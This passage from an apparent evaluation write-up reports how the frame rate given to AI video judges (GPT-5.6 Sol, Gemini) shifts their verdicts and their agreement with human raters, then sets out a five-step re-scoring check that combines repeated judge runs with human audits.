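| GPT-5.6 Sol, mean of all eight | 22.6 | 30.7 | 35.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, MiniMax H3 | 41.7 | 46.3 | 48.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Seedance 2.0 | 30.2 | 45.1 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Wan 3.0 | 24.9 | 44.4 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Wan 2.2 | 13.3 | 25.9 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, LTX 2.3 | 21.1 | 22.1 | 23.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, mean of all eight | 35.0 | 34.5 | 36.3 |

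MiniMax H3, Seedance 2.0 and Wan 3.0 took the top three places with both judges at every frame rate. But with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, Wan 3.0 rose from third at 2 frames per second to first at 8, Wan 2.2 rose from last to fourth, and LTX 2.3 fell from fourth to last. The result of comparing two similar systems could therefore depend on the judge's frame rate.

The scoring rules probably enlarged these changes. An item that couldn't be judged, for example because a moment was missing, counted as a failure in the main quality scores. One failed critical item also halved a clip's overall score, and two reduced it to zero.

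Four raters also scored every clip, with experts settling their disagreements. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores moved further from these human scores as the frame rate rose. Across the eight generators, the average difference was 8.8 points at 2 frames per second, 9.3 at 4 and 13.9 at 8. GPT-5.6 Sol was generally more lenient than the raters, and missing frames may have partly offset this. Gemini's scores barely changed with the frame rate but were 13 to 15 points from the human scores throughout, so consistency across frame rates does not show that a judge is accurate.

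These judges scored generated videos, not descriptions of videos. The test shows that frame rate alone can change a judge's verdicts, and that the effect varies between judges. Both findings should also hold for descriptions, because checking a claim about a brief event also means finding the event in still frames. The size of the changes and the stable top three may not carry over. The checklist items all required something to be visible, so missing frames mostly made the judge stricter. Descriptions also contain negative claims, such as "the cat never touched the cup", which are easier to accept when frames are missing.

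### A re-scoring check

Running a judge several times costs little compared with human checking. Islam and Song spent $9.11 running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite over 630 pairs, or about 1.5 cents each, while human verification cost about $4.70 per pair. A project can use repeated runs to decide which claims most need human checking.

1. *Fix and record the judge's frames.* As with the model's own frames, the log should contain the time of each frame that reached the judge, not just the requested rate.

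2. *Run the judge twice on the same frames.* Some verdicts change by chance, and in comparisons they can change with the order of the answers. Islam and Song found that weaker judges reversed about half of their verdicts when the two answers swapped places. The share of verdicts that change in this step is a baseline for the next one.

3. *Re-score at a second rate and from a shifted starting point.* Unlike the reversal test, which changes the order of the frames, this changes which moments the judge receives. The new runs should not duplicate each other. If the first run has a frame every 2 seconds, doubling the rate adds the odd seconds, and shifting the original frames by 1 second would only add the same ones. A shift of half a second adds a frame at 6.5 s, which catches the end of the cat's push. For a 0.3-second event at an unknown time, the first run has a 15 per cent chance of catching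 it, and the three runs together have a 45 per cent chance.

4. *Send claims whose verdict changes to a person with the clip.* A majority vote is a poor substitute. If only the shifted run caught the push, the other two could outvote the one run that had the evidence. With a text-only judge, there are no frames to vary, so the person should check the details that the reference neither confirms nor contradicts.

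5. *Audit a sample of the unchanged verdicts against the clip.* In the example, all three runs miss the push 55 per cent of the time, so they can agree because they share a gap. If a person checks 100 randomly chosen verdicts and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3 per cent. A second sample should concentrate on contact, order, counts and denials, because a low overall error rate can hide frequent mistakes on these claims.
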